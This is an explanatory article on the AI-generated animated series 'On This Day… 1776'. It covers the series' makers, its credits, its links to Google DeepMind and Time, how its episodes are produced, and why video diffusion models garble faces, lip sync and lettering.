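# "On This Day… 1776": Darren Aronofsky's AI-Made Series on the American Revolution

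## What is "On This Day… 1776", and who made it?

"On This Day… 1776" is a series of short animated videos about the American Revolution. AI generates the pictures, while people write the scripts, voice the characters, compose the music and edit the episodes. The series is produced by Primordial Soup, a New York studio that the filmmaker Darren Aronofsky founded in 2025 to make films with AI. The first two episodes were released on Time magazine's YouTube channel on 29 January 2026. Aronofsky is known for feature films such as "Pi", "Black Swan" and "The Whale", so his involvement with AI-made pictures drew a lot of attention to a small web series, most of it hostile.

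### The episodes

2026 is the 250th anniversary of American independence. In its launch announcement, Primordial Soup (2026) promised a new episode every week throughout the year, each timed to the anniversary of the event it depicts. The first five episodes each run four or five minutes, according to *On This Day... 1776* (2026), an entry in TheTVDB, an online database of television series. *AI Slop*, a German news item on the launch from heise online, gives a range of three to five minutes.

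The studio wanted to present the Revolution "not as a foregone conclusion but as a fragile experiment", and its scenes of cold, doubt and bad odds fit that aim. The third episode follows Henry Knox, a bookseller, as he hauls captured cannon across more than 300 miles of snow and ice. The fourth shows George Washington's dreams on the eve of his forty-fourth birthday, when he fears that his army will lose.

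"January 1: The Flag" opens the series outside Boston, with the British army in the city and colonial troops on the hills above it. King George III has declared the colonies in rebellion, and Washington, the colonists' commander, responds by raising the new Grand Union Flag over Prospect Hill. His irregular soldiers come from separate colonies and have only just begun to think of themselves as one side. Time's introduction to the series highlights the moment when Washington asks them to shout out where they are from, and one proudly answers "Delaware!"

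In the second episode, "January 10: Common Sense", Thomas Paine arrives from England, and Benjamin Franklin encourages him to write what others hesitate to say. Paine writes "Common Sense", the pamphlet that made the case for independence to a wide public. The summary on TheTVDB calls it "America's first meme". Time quoted the pamphlet's claim that in America "the law is king" and added that the project takes some of its immediacy from the headlines, so the makers probably meant viewers in 2026 to hear that line as a comment on current politics.

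Both episodes came out on Thursday 29 January 2026, after the anniversaries of the events they depict. Any listing that gives 1 January as the premiere has most likely copied the date of the flag-raising from the episode title. Primordial Soup described the first episode as arriving "250 years to the month" after the event, although the series title implies the same day. The next three episodes were also late, according to TheTVDB's dates.

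| Episode | Date in the title | Release in 2026 | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Flag | 1 January | 29 January | 28 |
| Common Sense | 10 January | 29 January | 19 |
| The Guns of Ticonderoga | 26 January | 11 February | 16 |
| Dreams of Doubt | 22 February | 26 February | 4 |
| Massacre Day | 5 March | 17 March | 12 |

The series did not keep to a weekly schedule either. Time (2026) posted the tenth episode, about Thomas Jefferson and the Declaration of Independence, on 30 June. At one episode a week, there would have been more than twenty by then.

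### Models, prompts, shots and takes

A generative video model is an AI system that produces new video from a text description, a still image or another video. It has learned from existing footage how things look and move, and it computes new frames to fit a request.

That request is called the prompt, and it consists of text, and sometimes images, describing what the model should produce. For the scene on Prospect Hill, an artist might describe a tall officer in a blue coat hauling up a striped flag on a winter morning, and attach a picture of the officer's face. Starting from a picture in this way is common. In *Behind "ANCESTRA"* (2025), Kory Mathewson, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes several scenes made this way for "Ancestra", an earlier Primordial Soup film. The team first generated still images, then animated them with a video model, using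 more text to guide the movement.

In filmmaking, a shot is one continuous piece of footage between two cuts, and an episode is a string of shots. A take is one attempt at a shot. On a film set, the actors repeat the moment until the director has what they want. Here a take is one video from the model, and an artist who dislikes it reruns or rewrites the prompt to get a different video. So the people making the series choose among results more than they control them, which caused much of what viewers later complained about.

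### The credits

Aronofsky is the executive producer, with overall charge of the production, but not the director. Primordial Soup credited no director in the launch announcement, though the series seems to have more than one. Ubiratã Online's *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn*, an unsigned copy of what appears to be the Hollywood Reporter's launch story, lists directors among the crew, along with editors, artists and designers, but gives no names.

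Lucas Sussman leads the writers' room. Ari Handel's role is less clear. Ubiratã Online describes both men as Aronofsky's longtime writing partners and as executive producers alongside him, while Primordial Soup's announcement doesn't mention Handel. He may well have worked on the scripts, but the only role on record for him is executive producer.

Jordan Dykstra composed the score. Artists working with "a variety of generative AI tools" made the pictures, and a post-production team edited the episodes, mixed the sound and graded the colour. The studio named nobody in either group. It didn't name the voice actors either, although it said twice that they belong to SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, voice actors and broadcasters. Inverse noted the missing credits in its review. Leaving out the actors' names is odd, because the studio heavily emphasised the human voices when it explained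 that AI had not done everything.

The announcement also names Time Studios, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. Time Studios, the magazine's film and television arm, distributes the series. Salesforce, a business-software company whose co-founder Marc Benioff bought Time in 2018, gave the "support" that made the production possible. The crew used Salesforce's messaging service, Slack, to coordinate writers, designers and AI specialists in different parts of the world.

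### Primordial Soup and its deal with Google

Aronofsky's studio, Primordial Soup, debuted publicly on 20 May 2025 at Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, as a partner of Google DeepMind. At the event, Google also unveiled Veo 3, DeepMind's latest generative video model, and Flow, an AI editing tool. The studio received access to the new tools, according to TheWrap's *Darren Aronofsky's AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Partners With Google DeepMind*.

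The partnership's declared purpose was to put artists in control of how storytellers use AI. World Screen's *Darren Aronofsky Pacts with Google DeepMind* reports that DeepMind would provide video tools at an early stage and use the partnership to inform the development of new ones. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained the benefits in *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?* (2025), a Financial Times interview he and Aronofsky gave shortly before the first film came out. Filmmakers could tell DeepMind what they wanted the models to do, and ordinary users would eventually benefit on services such as YouTube. Hassabis also had a scientific interest in video, because it tests whether an AI system knows enough about gravity, light and the way liquids behave to understand the world.

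In a statement that Google (2025) posted with its video of the announcement, Aronofsky argued for AI by comparing it to sound, colour and visual effects, each of which let filmmakers tell stories they could not tell before. The comparison works best for visual effects, because sound and colour added to what a camera recorded, whereas a video model can work without a recording. Aronofsky and Hassabis discussed the subject again in a conference session, Google's *Darren Aronofsky and Demis Hassabis on storytelling in the age of AI*. They had known each other since 1999, when both spoke about the future of storytelling at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London.

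The studio's motto, "Make soup, not slop", dates from the same weeks. "Slop" is a dismissive word for AI-generated material that people find careless or low in quality. Aronofsky offered the phrase when the Financial Times asked him about the idea behind the company. He said AI had shown everyone images they had never seen before, but that people do not really remember them. He thought the images lacked storytelling and the emotion that comes with it. By that standard, a Primordial Soup film succeeds if its story stays with the viewer, however the pictures were made. Reviewers of "On This Day… 1776" readily used the motto against the series.

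By July 2026, the studio was calling itself "an AI-native storytelling studio" on its website (Pearl, 2026, *Darren Aronofsky's Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies*). That month it also filed papers to raise $15 million from investors (Gonzalez, 2026, *Darren Aronofsky's AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Seeks $15 Million*).

### Did Google DeepMind take part?

Accounts of Google DeepMind's role in the series differ widely. Primordial Soup's launch announcement said the series "was made in part with AI from Google DeepMind", and Time put nearly the same sentence under the ninth and tenth episodes on YouTube. TechRadar's *This project is a glimpse at what thoughtful, creative, artist-led use* goes further and opens by saying that Aronofsky and Google DeepMind "have launched" the series together. Ubiratã Online's copy of the trade story is more careful at first, saying that the series draws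 on DeepMind's technology and that the studio has a deal with the laboratory, but it later calls the show "the DeepMind series". But the technology site Ars Technica reported that DeepMind is not involved in the project.

The studio and Ars Technica can both be right, because a production can use a company's software without the company's staff working on it. The two partners' public account of their deal also suggests that the series is not a joint production, because the deal they described was not for a year-long show from a writers' room. Mathewson described three short films, each with an emerging director, Aronofsky as mentor and DeepMind's team in support. Three weeks after "On This Day… 1776" began, IT Brief New Zealand's *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate* (2026) still described the deal as covering three short films.

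For "Ancestra", DeepMind assembled its own team of animators, designers, writers and researchers, and developed new features of its video model to meet the director's needs. The credits of "On This Day… 1776" show no similar contribution, and the only executive Primordial Soup quoted in the launch announcement was Ben Bitonti, who runs Time Studios. This evidence suggests that the company only supplied tools and that TechRadar overstated DeepMind's role. The studio may still have got those tools, or got them early or cheaply, because of the 2025 partnership. Neither company has published the contract, so calling the series "part of the DeepMind deal" is a reasonable guess.

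It is also a guess that the tool was Veo. Primordial Soup named Veo in its launch announcement, but only in the standard company description of Google DeepMind at the bottom. That description doesn't show what the artists used, since it also lists Lyria, which generates music, although Dykstra composed the score, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Elsewhere in the announcement, the studio wrote only of "a variety" of tools, and Time's descriptions of the ninth and tenth episodes are no more specific. DeepMind did confirm that "Ancestra" used Veo. Since Veo is DeepMind's main video model and the studio had been working with it for months, Veo very likely produced some of the footage. The makers have not said in any of these places how much it produced, or which other companies' models produced the rest.

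### Did Time commission the series?

Time is variously said to have commissioned, licensed or distributed the series. A publisher that commissions a series orders it before it exists and normally pays for it. One that licenses a series acquires the right to show something another company made. Distributing is the loosest term, because it means bringing the work to an audience, whoever paid for it.

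In the launch announcement, the makers call Time Studios the "distribution partner" and name Primordial Soup as the producer. Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky's AI Series "1776" Draws Backlash* reports that Time Studios is licensing and distributing the series. This is compatible with the announcement and may be a more exact account of the same arrangement, though Dark Horizons is a secondary source. There is less evidence that the series was commissioned. The Nightly's *Primordial Soup*, an Australian article, comes close to saying so when it describes the videos as made "for Time magazine", but that could be shorthand for where they appeared.

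Time encouraged the confusion by introducing the series to its readers as "a new TIME Studios project" without mentioning Primordial Soup. Anyone who read only that page would think the magazine had made the series itself. Time's YouTube descriptions of the ninth and tenth episodes do credit Primordial Soup as the producer.

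## How is an episode made?

The fullest account comes from someone on the production who spoke anonymously to Ars Technica for an interview published in February 2026. According to this source, each video takes weeks to make. Writers produce a script, and the team then makes a storyboard, gathers visual references for the places and characters, and designs the shots. After that, artists use a video model to generate the footage one shot at a time, often with many takes. The remaining steps are similar to those for any other film: editing, visual effects, actors' voices, music, sound mixing and colour correction.

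One anonymous person is weak evidence, and anyone on the production had a reason to stress the human labour, because hostile critics treated the series as machine-made. But the account agrees with Primordial Soup's launch announcement where the two overlap. The account dates from the early weeks of a year-long series, and the team may have worked differently by the summer, since new video models came out throughout 2026.

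### Planning the shots

The first episode, "The Flag", has to get from King George III's declaration to the flag-raising outside Boston in four or five minutes. Human writers, led by Lucas Sussman, write the script. The team then turns it into a storyboard, a sequence of pictures that shows what the viewer will see in each shot. Film crews have worked this way for decades because it is cheap to throw out a bad idea while it is still a sketch.

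Next the team decides what everything looks like. This takes more care than in a filmed series, where the actor playing Washington has the same face in every shot. A video model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a prompt for "George Washington in a blue coat" can produce a different-looking man each time an artist runs it. Supplying the same reference picture with every request reduces this variation. The king's chamber and Prospect Hill need reference pictures for the same reason. People choose these pictures but may well generate them with an image model, as the team did on "Ancestra", the studio's first film.

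Shot design comes last. A person decides where the camera stands, who is in the frame and how everything moves, while allowing for the model's weaknesses. Inverse's reviewer was amused that the king snatches a paper from an aide in a series of jump cuts, abrupt skips forward within one movement. The reviewer blamed the limits of the technology, which is plausible. To show the snatch in one shot, a model has to get two people, their hands and a sheet of paper right at the same time. It is easier to generate the reach, the grab and the king holding the paper separately, and hope that the viewer connects them.

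### Generating the footage

At this stage the model does the work that a camera crew and actors would do on a set. An artist judges each take. The source told Ars Technica that a usable shot might come on the first take, the 12th or the 40th.

This is why the source compared the process to live-action filming. The studio calls the series animated, but a traditional animator decides how each figure moves and corrects the drawing until it is right. Generating video is closer to directing actors, because the artist can ask for a movement but can't control it frame by frame.

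The comparison is imperfect, though. An actor can do the same thing again a little slower. When an artist changes a few words of a prompt and reruns it, the pace may improve while the coat, the light and the crowd in the background all change too, so fixing one fault can introduce another.

Another Google DeepMind film, "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", illustrates how much trouble this causes. It is a short animation about a woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake, directed by Connie He, who used to work at Pixar. According to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, the team taught Veo the film's drawing style, then used only text prompts to generate scenes. The woman looked right, but her movements were "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre".

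The team stopped describing movement in words and had animators make a rough version of each shot with ordinary animation software. The model then turned it into a finished picture that followed the animators' motion. The researchers also built tools for repairing one part of a video without changing the rest. In one shot the heroine's hair had the wrong outline, so a researcher marked the area where hair was missing and had Veo add a tuft there. Google reports that even with these tools, no final shot came from a single generation, and the team critiqued each one over several rounds.

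Those animators worked with DeepMind researchers, who built new tools as problems came up. The people making "On This Day… 1776" apparently had no such help, and the 40 takes for one shot suggest that they often had to start again from scratch when a repair would have been enough.

Primordial Soup's *Generative Artist*, an undated job advertisement, describes an artist who runs the AI stage of the studio's "hybrid production pipeline" from first concept to final output and must keep characters and settings consistent over many shots and episodes. The studio prefers people with a background in visual effects or filmmaking. It also wants them to know when not to use AI tools, and it warns that speed matters as much as quality.

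In a job advertisement, Primordial Soup requires experience with tools such as Veo, Runway, Seedance, Kling, Luma, Comfy and Higgsfield. Several competing companies in China and the United States make these tools. The advertisement covers Primordial Soup's work in general, so it doesn't prove that any particular tool was used in "On This Day… 1776". But it makes it more likely that the "variety of generative AI tools" mentioned in the launch announcement included models from Google's competitors.

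The makers have not said how many takes a whole episode needs, but an unrelated film offers a rough scale. *Behind the Madhouse* (AI Creator House, 2026) describes the company's own AI-made historical film about the reporter Nellie Bly, which runs just under 25 minutes, has more than 240 finished shots, and took roughly 300 hours of work. That comes to about six seconds a shot and 12 hours of work for each finished minute. At the same rates, a four- or five-minute episode of "On This Day… 1776" would have 40 to 50 shots and take 50 to 60 hours. If each shot needed 12 takes, which is only a guess based on the source's middle figure, the artists would generate between 48 minutes and an hour of video and keep less than a tenth of it.

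Sixty hours is a week and a half of full-time work for one person. Primordial Soup had a team spread over several countries, so if each video took "weeks", either it needed much more labour per minute than the Nellie Bly film or there was a lot of waiting between stages. Both seem possible. An artist can't start on a shot until someone has approved its references, and if two shots don't fit together, the editor has to send one back.

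### Why the shots are short

According to the source, the shots in the series are short because the longer a generated shot runs, the more chances it has to go wrong.

Suppose that every second of generated video has a 5% chance of containing an error bad enough to spoil the take, and that each second is independent of the others. A one-second take then succeeds 95% of the time. A two-second take has to get through both seconds, so its chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For a take of *n* seconds, the chance is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

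chance of a clean take = 0.95ⁿ

An 8-second take succeeds about 66% of the time, and a 20-second take only about 36%. The average number of takes needed is one divided by the success rate, so an 8-second shot needs about 1.5 takes and a 20-second shot about 2.8.

Suppose a scene needs 40 seconds of usable footage. If the artist builds it from five 8-second shots, each shot requires about 12 seconds of generated video on average, for a total of about 60 seconds. With two 20-second shots, each requires about 56 seconds, for a total of about 112. Using the longer shots therefore requires nearly twice as much generated video for a scene of the same length. This is more expensive, since studios often pay for generated video by the second, and it takes longer, since someone has to watch every take.

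These numbers are much too optimistic. If two takes in three succeeded, an artist would need a 12th take about once in 160,000 shots and a 40th practically never, but the source said both happen. If an 8-second take instead succeeds only one time in 12, an error rate of about 27% a second, the advantage of short shots becomes enormous.

| Length of each shot | Video needed for 40 usable seconds, at a 5% error rate | Video needed for 40 usable seconds, at about 27% |
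|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 49 seconds | 2 minutes 19 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 112 seconds | about 5½ hours |

At the higher error rate, a single 20-second shot would need about 500 takes. No production on a weekly schedule could produce that many, so if the real rate was close to that, the team had little choice but to keep its shots short.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the seconds are independent, because each moment in a real video has to continue the one before. Once a face has changed shape, it tends to stay changed, so ten bad seconds may come from a single error. If errors cluster like this, a long take is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But a shot that begins from a reference picture may drift away from it over time, which makes errors more likely in the 18th second than in the 2nd. Either effect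 could be larger, depending on the model.

Takes of the same shot aren't independent either. A portrait of Paine thinking by a window is easy, but the shot of the king's snatched paper is hard on every attempt because the prompt and reference picture stay the same. This probably explains the source's huge range better than luck does. Some shots work at once, while others keep failing until the artist changes the request or designs a different shot. An artist may also reject a take with no visible error, whatever its length, because the expression is wrong for the scene.

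The calculation also assumes that a take with a mistake is entirely unusable. An editor can often keep the first ten seconds of a 20-second take that goes wrong at second 15, so attempting a long shot is less wasteful than the table implies.

Very short shots require more cuts, which the table doesn't account for, and faces, clothes and light have to match at every cut. Forty seconds of film has nine cuts if it is made of 4-second shots, but only one if it is made of 20-second shots. A shot that is fine by itself may be unusable beside its neighbour, so the most efficient length is probably somewhere in the middle. The software also limited shot length, since Veo 3 generated only eight seconds in a single pass when it came out in 2025. Viewers notice when a film can never hold a shot. A long look at a worried commander lets an audience work out what he is thinking, which is difficult to achieve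 in pieces of a few seconds.

### Voices, editing and upload

Human actors provide the voices. The source told Ars Technica that the team did use AI voices, but only as temporary tracks. Editors on ordinary films do something similar when they record a line themselves before the actor is available. A temporary track lets editors work out how long a speech lasts and where they could cut, and its delivery can be flat because the audience will never hear it.

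Human actors voice the characters, although Veo 3 can generate speech and other sound along with the picture. With no actors on camera, the voices are the only human performances in an episode, and they have to convey whatever feeling the faces fail to show. Inverse's reviewer found that the faces showed only a few expressions, such as worried, angry and proud.

An actor will rarely speak a line at exactly the pace of the temporary voice track, so mouth movements that match it may not match the actor's recording. The team would have to either record the actors before generating the close-ups or adjust the mouths afterwards.

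People also do the finishing work. Editors choose, trim and order the takes. Effects artists can then repair or combine shots, Jordan Dykstra's score is added, and sound mixers balance the voices, music and noises. In colour grading, a colourist adjusts colour and brightness across the film, and here also has to make separately generated takes look like the same day. Two generated takes of the same winter morning may differ a good deal, whereas footage from one camera on one afternoon has more or less the same light throughout.

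TVBEurope's *Darren Aronofsky employs Google DeepMind to recreate the AI-merican Revolution* describes the work the studio credited to its post-production team as done "by humans". People were surely in charge, but the studio's own wording doesn't rule out AI tools, which many film crews now use in editing to clean up sound or remove an object from a shot.

Some journalists have missed this division of labour. In May 2026, TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) described the episodes as "completely AI-made", which is fair for the pictures but contradicts what the makers have said about the writing, voices, music and editing. eWEEK's *Darren Aronofsky Reimagines the Revolutionary War Through AI* (2026), published the day after the launch, more accurately called the method a blend of AI and traditional work.

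The finished episode then goes up on Time's YouTube channel. YouTube requires uploaders to declare realistic AI-generated footage, so a person normally does this last step too.

### How "Ancestra" was different

Google DeepMind has described the making of "Ancestra" in much more detail than anyone has described the making of "On This Day… 1776". The short film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 13 June 2025. It is about a mother whose child is born with a hole in its heart, and the director, Eliza McNitt, based it on her own birth. McNitt already knew Aronofsky, who had been an executive producer of her virtual-reality work "Spheres", according to Sundance Institute's *The Poetry of the Prompt*.

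"Ancestra" is mostly a conventional production with AI sequences added. It has a live cast and a film crew, and Mathewson says more than 200 experts in traditional filmmaking worked on it. McNitt wrote the script and planned the live-action scenes with a storyboard artist. DeepMind's team generated pictures for scenes a camera couldn't easily capture, such as a baby in the womb or the inside of a hatching crocodile egg.

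Work on those scenes began with prompts. The team gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, photographs that McNitt's father had taken on the day she was born, and asked it to describe them in precise visual detail. They then used the descriptions as prompts for new images and videos. This is a clever use of a language model, because most people can recognise the look of an old family photograph but would struggle to describe its light, colour and texture.

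The baby also had to look the same from scene to scene, so the team fine-tuned Imagen, Google's image model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, here reference images in the style McNitt wanted. This changes the model itself, so the style no longer depends on how well each prompt describes it. The team then animated the resulting stills with Veo's image-to-video feature.

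To control camera movement, the team used another method, which DeepMind calls motion matching. For one scene, McNitt wanted the camera to travel through a human body and arrive in the womb just as a baby is born by caesarean section. The team built a 3D model of a body, moved a virtual camera through it and recorded a rough draft of the shot. Veo then generated a new video with the same movement, while text prompts controlled what the viewer would see. Motion matching was also used for a sequence of natural holes closing up, which refers to the hole in the baby's heart. For that sequence, the team gave Veo videos of the movement to copy.

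The birth scene combined filmed and generated pictures in the same frame. The team gave Veo the live-action footage, a text description and a marked area where the baby should go. Veo added a newborn there and left the rest of the picture unchanged, and effects artists refined the result by hand. Mathewson argues that babies made with older visual effects can look uncanny, and that getting the performance a director wants from them is slow and difficult.

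DeepMind developed the personalised style, the motion matching and the blending of filmed and generated footage for this film. Mathewson also writes that Veo could produce high-quality scenes "in just a few minutes". This is a favourable way to measure production time, and DeepMind makes Veo and wants filmmakers to adopt it. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the model's time, not the photographs, the fine-tuning, the 3D body or the finishing by hand. Similarly, a model may need only minutes for a take of "On This Day… 1776" while an episode takes weeks.

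There is only patchy evidence that the series used all the methods the studio had learned on "Ancestra".

| Method | "Ancestra" | "On This Day… 1776" |
|---|---|---|
| Live actors on camera | Yes | No, actors provide only the voices |
| Storyboards | Yes | Yes |
| Reference pictures | Yes, from Imagen | Yes, but their origin is unclear |
| Gemini for writing prompts | Yes | Unknown |
| A fine-tuned image model | Yes | Unknown |
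| Image-to-video | Yes, with Veo | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Motion matching | Yes | Unknown |
| Generated figures added to filmed footage | Yes | Unlikely in a fully animated series |
| Editing, mixing and grading by people | Yes | Yes |

Image-to-video is the safest guess among the unconfirmed methods. The source described visual references for the places and characters, and the most direct way to use such a picture is to have a model start from it. Fine-tuning would also make sense for a series that shows Washington repeatedly. Motion matching seems less likely. It requires someone to build or film a draft of every shot, which is worthwhile for one long journey through a body but takes a lot of time when an episode is due every week. A team with that much control over movement would also probably not need 40 takes for a shot.

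The two productions also differed in what the models had to generate. In the scenes Mathewson describes, Veo mostly had to show things that few viewers have ever seen, like an unborn baby or an egg from the inside, and none of them speak, so hardly anyone can tell if a detail is wrong. "On This Day… 1776" consists largely of men talking to each other in rooms and camps, and everybody knows how a talking face looks.

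## What causes the errors in faces, lip movement and lettering?

The first episode opens with King George III declaring the colonies in rebellion. Defector's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI Videos Are A Fitting Tribute To America, I Guess* describes his lips as moving at the wrong speed for the voice. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky’s On This Day … 1776* reports the same mismatch throughout the series.

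The king's skin also looks strange. In a close-up, the New Republic's critic saw a sharp ear beside a blurred, scaly cheek, and fine lines like those on a banknote portrait instead of pores. Johnston, in *Darren Aronofsky’s AI American Revolution Is Even Worse Than It Looks*, noticed wrinkles that come and go within a single shot. The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution* calls the characters "waxen". PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* is less critical of the faces, but mentions a gloss on almost every shot, like that of a photograph with too much contrast.

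On a copy of "Common Sense", the word "America" looks more like "Aamerledd", and some of the other text is illegible. Viewers noticed the misspelling on launch day, and Daily Dot reprinted a post from that day with a screenshot of it. PetaPixel also found the constant cutting between very short shots jarring, and Johnston pointed to the jump cuts as the king snatches a paper from his aide.

Some of the faults, such as waxy skin and misspelled words, are visible in a single frame, while others, such as vanishing wrinkles and lips that lag behind the speech, only appear over time. The two kinds probably have different causes. Defector describes the second kind when it argues that most AI videos like this look convincing when paused but not when they move. The New Republic's critic noticed the first kind after pausing on Washington's face and seeing lines like cracks in dry clay.

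### How a video diffusion model works

Veo is the most likely source of at least some of the footage. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes one version of the model, Veo 3, as a latent diffusion model. Engineers train a diffusion model to remove noise from data, and it generates video by starting with noise and removing it in steps. "Latent" means the model works on a compressed version of the video instead of the pixels.

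Compression comes first because video contains so much data. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the clip contains about 530 million numbers. A network called an encoder replaces them with a much smaller set. Google doesn't give the ratio for Veo, but several openly published models shrink height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keep 16 numbers for each resulting block. That would reduce the clip to about 11 million numbers, 48 times fewer. A matching decoder turns the compressed version back into frames at the end.

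During training, the engineers take a compressed real clip and mix random noise into it:

zₜ = aₜz₀ + bₜε

Here z₀ is the compressed clip, ε is random noise of the same size, and zₜ is the mixture of the two at noise level t, in proportions aₜ and bₜ. As t rises, the mixture goes from nearly all clip to nearly all noise.

The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a caption describing the clip, and it estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

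L = E[ ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

In this formula, f is the network, c is the caption and f(zₜ, t, c) is the network's estimate of the noise. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences between each number in the true noise and its estimate. E is the average over many clips, noise levels and draws of noise. This loss comes from a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, which Google's report links to. Google has not published Veo's exact loss, and many newer models estimate a closely related quantity instead of the noise.

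Suppose a single number in the clip is 2, the noise is −1, and the two are mixed in proportions of 0.6 and 0.8. The mixture is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. If the network estimates the noise as −0.7, the squared error is 0.09. Working backwards from that estimate gives a clip value of (0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ 0.6 = 1.6, which is fairly close to 2.

The software starts a new clip from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens of steps. The early steps set the layout and broad movement, and the later ones fill in detail. The result is only a plausible match for the prompt, because there is no original clip to recover. Different starting noise produces a different clip, so an artist can get a new take by running the same prompt again.

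Most diffusion models also exaggerate the influence of the prompt, using a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt, p, and one without it, u. The software then combines them:

guided estimate = u + w(p − u)

The number w sets the strength of the guidance. If u is 0.2 and p is 0.5, a w of 5 gives 1.7, well beyond either estimate. Strong guidance makes a video match its prompt more closely but tends to produce harsh contrast, saturated colours and less variety between results.

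### Why long clips are costly

Google describes Veo's denoising network as a transformer. A transformer's central operation is attention, which lets each piece of the clip use information from other pieces. The colour of Washington's coat in the last second can therefore depend on its colour in the first.

In the simplest form of attention, the network compares every piece with every other piece, so a clip with N pieces needs N × N comparisons. Many models treat each two-by-two patch of the compressed video as one piece. The eight-second clip then has 172,800 pieces and needs about 30 billion comparisons every time attention runs. A 16-second clip has twice as many pieces and needs four times as many comparisons, about 119 billion.

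The total computation for a clip rises somewhat less steeply, because computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the clip's length. Developers can also reduce computation a great deal by limiting attention to nearby pieces. The last second then has only an indirect connection to the first, so the coat is more likely to change colour. Google has not said which arrangement Veo uses.

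### Lips and voices

Primordial Soup has not published its models or settings, so any link between this process and an error on screen is an inference. That inference is strongest for the errors in lip movement.

According to Google's report, Veo 3 applies diffusion jointly to compressed audio and video. The network has therefore learned from clips in which mouths and voices match, so a character's lips should roughly fit the speech Veo generates. But human actors voice the series, and if the team generated the video with Veo's own speech or with none, nothing in the process matched the lip movements to the actors' speech.

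An editor can easily correct a constant delay between the voice and the lips, but not a difference in pace. Suppose the generated king takes four seconds to say a sentence and the actor takes five. If the editor lines up the first word, the lips finish a second early. If the editor lines up the last word instead, the error moves to the beginning. Viewers can notice a mismatch of around a tenth of a second, so even a much closer performance would look wrong. A difference in pace would explain why Defector's critic complained about the speed of the lips.

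If this is right, the fault comes partly from the choice of human actors, which the studio had offered as proof of its good intentions. Generated voices might have fitted the mouths better, but they would have been hard to direct. Google found Veo 3's deepfakes (fake videos of real people) much less controllable than those from specialised tools, "particularly with respect to speech". Other AI films have had the same trouble. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of TCL’s First Commercially Streaming AI Movies* reports that the directors of films from the television maker TCL sometimes could not match the sound to the lips.

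The team could also have repaired the mouths afterwards by dubbing, which changes the mouth in an existing video. *UniSync* (2026), a paper on lip sync, separates dubbing from methods that animate a still portrait to fit a recording. Dubbing suits a finished shot of King George better because it keeps the background and head movement, but the paper notes that current dubbing methods struggle to get the mouth right and keep it consistent with the rest of the picture.

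*From Inpainting to Editing* (2025) describes one way to match lip movement to sound. The method starts from a diffusion model and adds a second test during training. One network summarises eight frames of video as a list of numbers, another does the same for the accompanying sound, and the training rewards a close match between the two lists. A small add-on to the model handles the lips during only part of the denoising.

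The method's lip sync was better when that add-on worked earlier in the process. It scored 8.56 when the add-on worked between noise levels 0.8 and 0.4, where 1 is pure noise, and 8.03 when it worked between 0.6 and 0.2. An automatic system gives the score by comparing sound and picture, and higher is better. The shape of the mouth seems to settle fairly early, before the fine detail of the skin, so a late correction can change it less. The tests used HDTF, a collection of high-definition talking-head videos, and a king in profile under dramatic light is presumably harder to lip-sync.

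### Faces that change

Unlike a camera filming an actor, a video model has no real face to work from, so it has to generate the wrinkles in each part of the clip. Attention makes them likely to match the wrinkles a moment earlier but doesn't guarantee it. When the head turns or the light changes, the model has to get the fine detail right again in a new position. A coat is large enough to stay consistent through these changes, but a wrinkle is only a few pixels wide and may be thinner than a single block of the compressed video.

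Washington's crow's feet suggest the same thing. In the first episode, the picture imitates a lens coming into focus on his face, but the New Republic's critic saw the lines grow bolder without the face becoming clearer. Focusing a real lens brings out detail that is already there. The model may have learned that focusing makes edges stronger, and strengthened the edges it had already generated.

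*Gloria* (2026) notes that errors accumulate as a generated video gets longer, degrading both the character's appearance and identity. To keep the character consistent, it proposes a fixed set of "content anchors", frames that show the character from several angles and with different expressions. The model refers to these throughout, so it doesn't have to rely on its own earlier output, which may already contain mistakes.

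Inconsistencies between shots have a simpler cause. The model's attention doesn't extend from one shot to another, so only the prompt and the reference pictures keep a character's appearance consistent. A portrait of Thomas Paine from the front doesn't fully show his left ear, so the model may give him a different one in each shot.

*VideoMemory* (2026) addresses this by storing information about each character, prop and background in a story and using it for every new shot. The researchers built a test of 54 cases and compared their method with five others. Five people each judged 270 pairs of videos and chose the more consistent video in each pair. They preferred the new method 95.8% of the time for characters and backgrounds, but that is the highest figure in the study, and five judges are few. Automatic measurements also favored the method, and its lead grew as the number of shots increased,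 which is the more useful finding for an episode with dozens of shots.

*EM-Vid* (2026) suggests that consistency between shots competes with the visual quality of each shot. It compares another memory method with Wan2.2, an openly available video model without one. The memory method kept subjects more alike from shot to shot, but Wan2.2 scored highest on the visual quality of individual shots. If the two goals do compete, an artist who always keeps the best-looking take may end up with a worse sequence, because the best-looking Washington may not match the one in the previous shot.

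The waxy gloss may come from guidance. Strong guidance tends to produce harsh contrast and saturated colour. It also tends to reduce variety, which could help explain why Johnston found the men in the series almost identical. But a person could have caused some of this. A colourist who wanted candlelight and winter sunsets might have chosen the uniformly orange lighting that Defector mentions.

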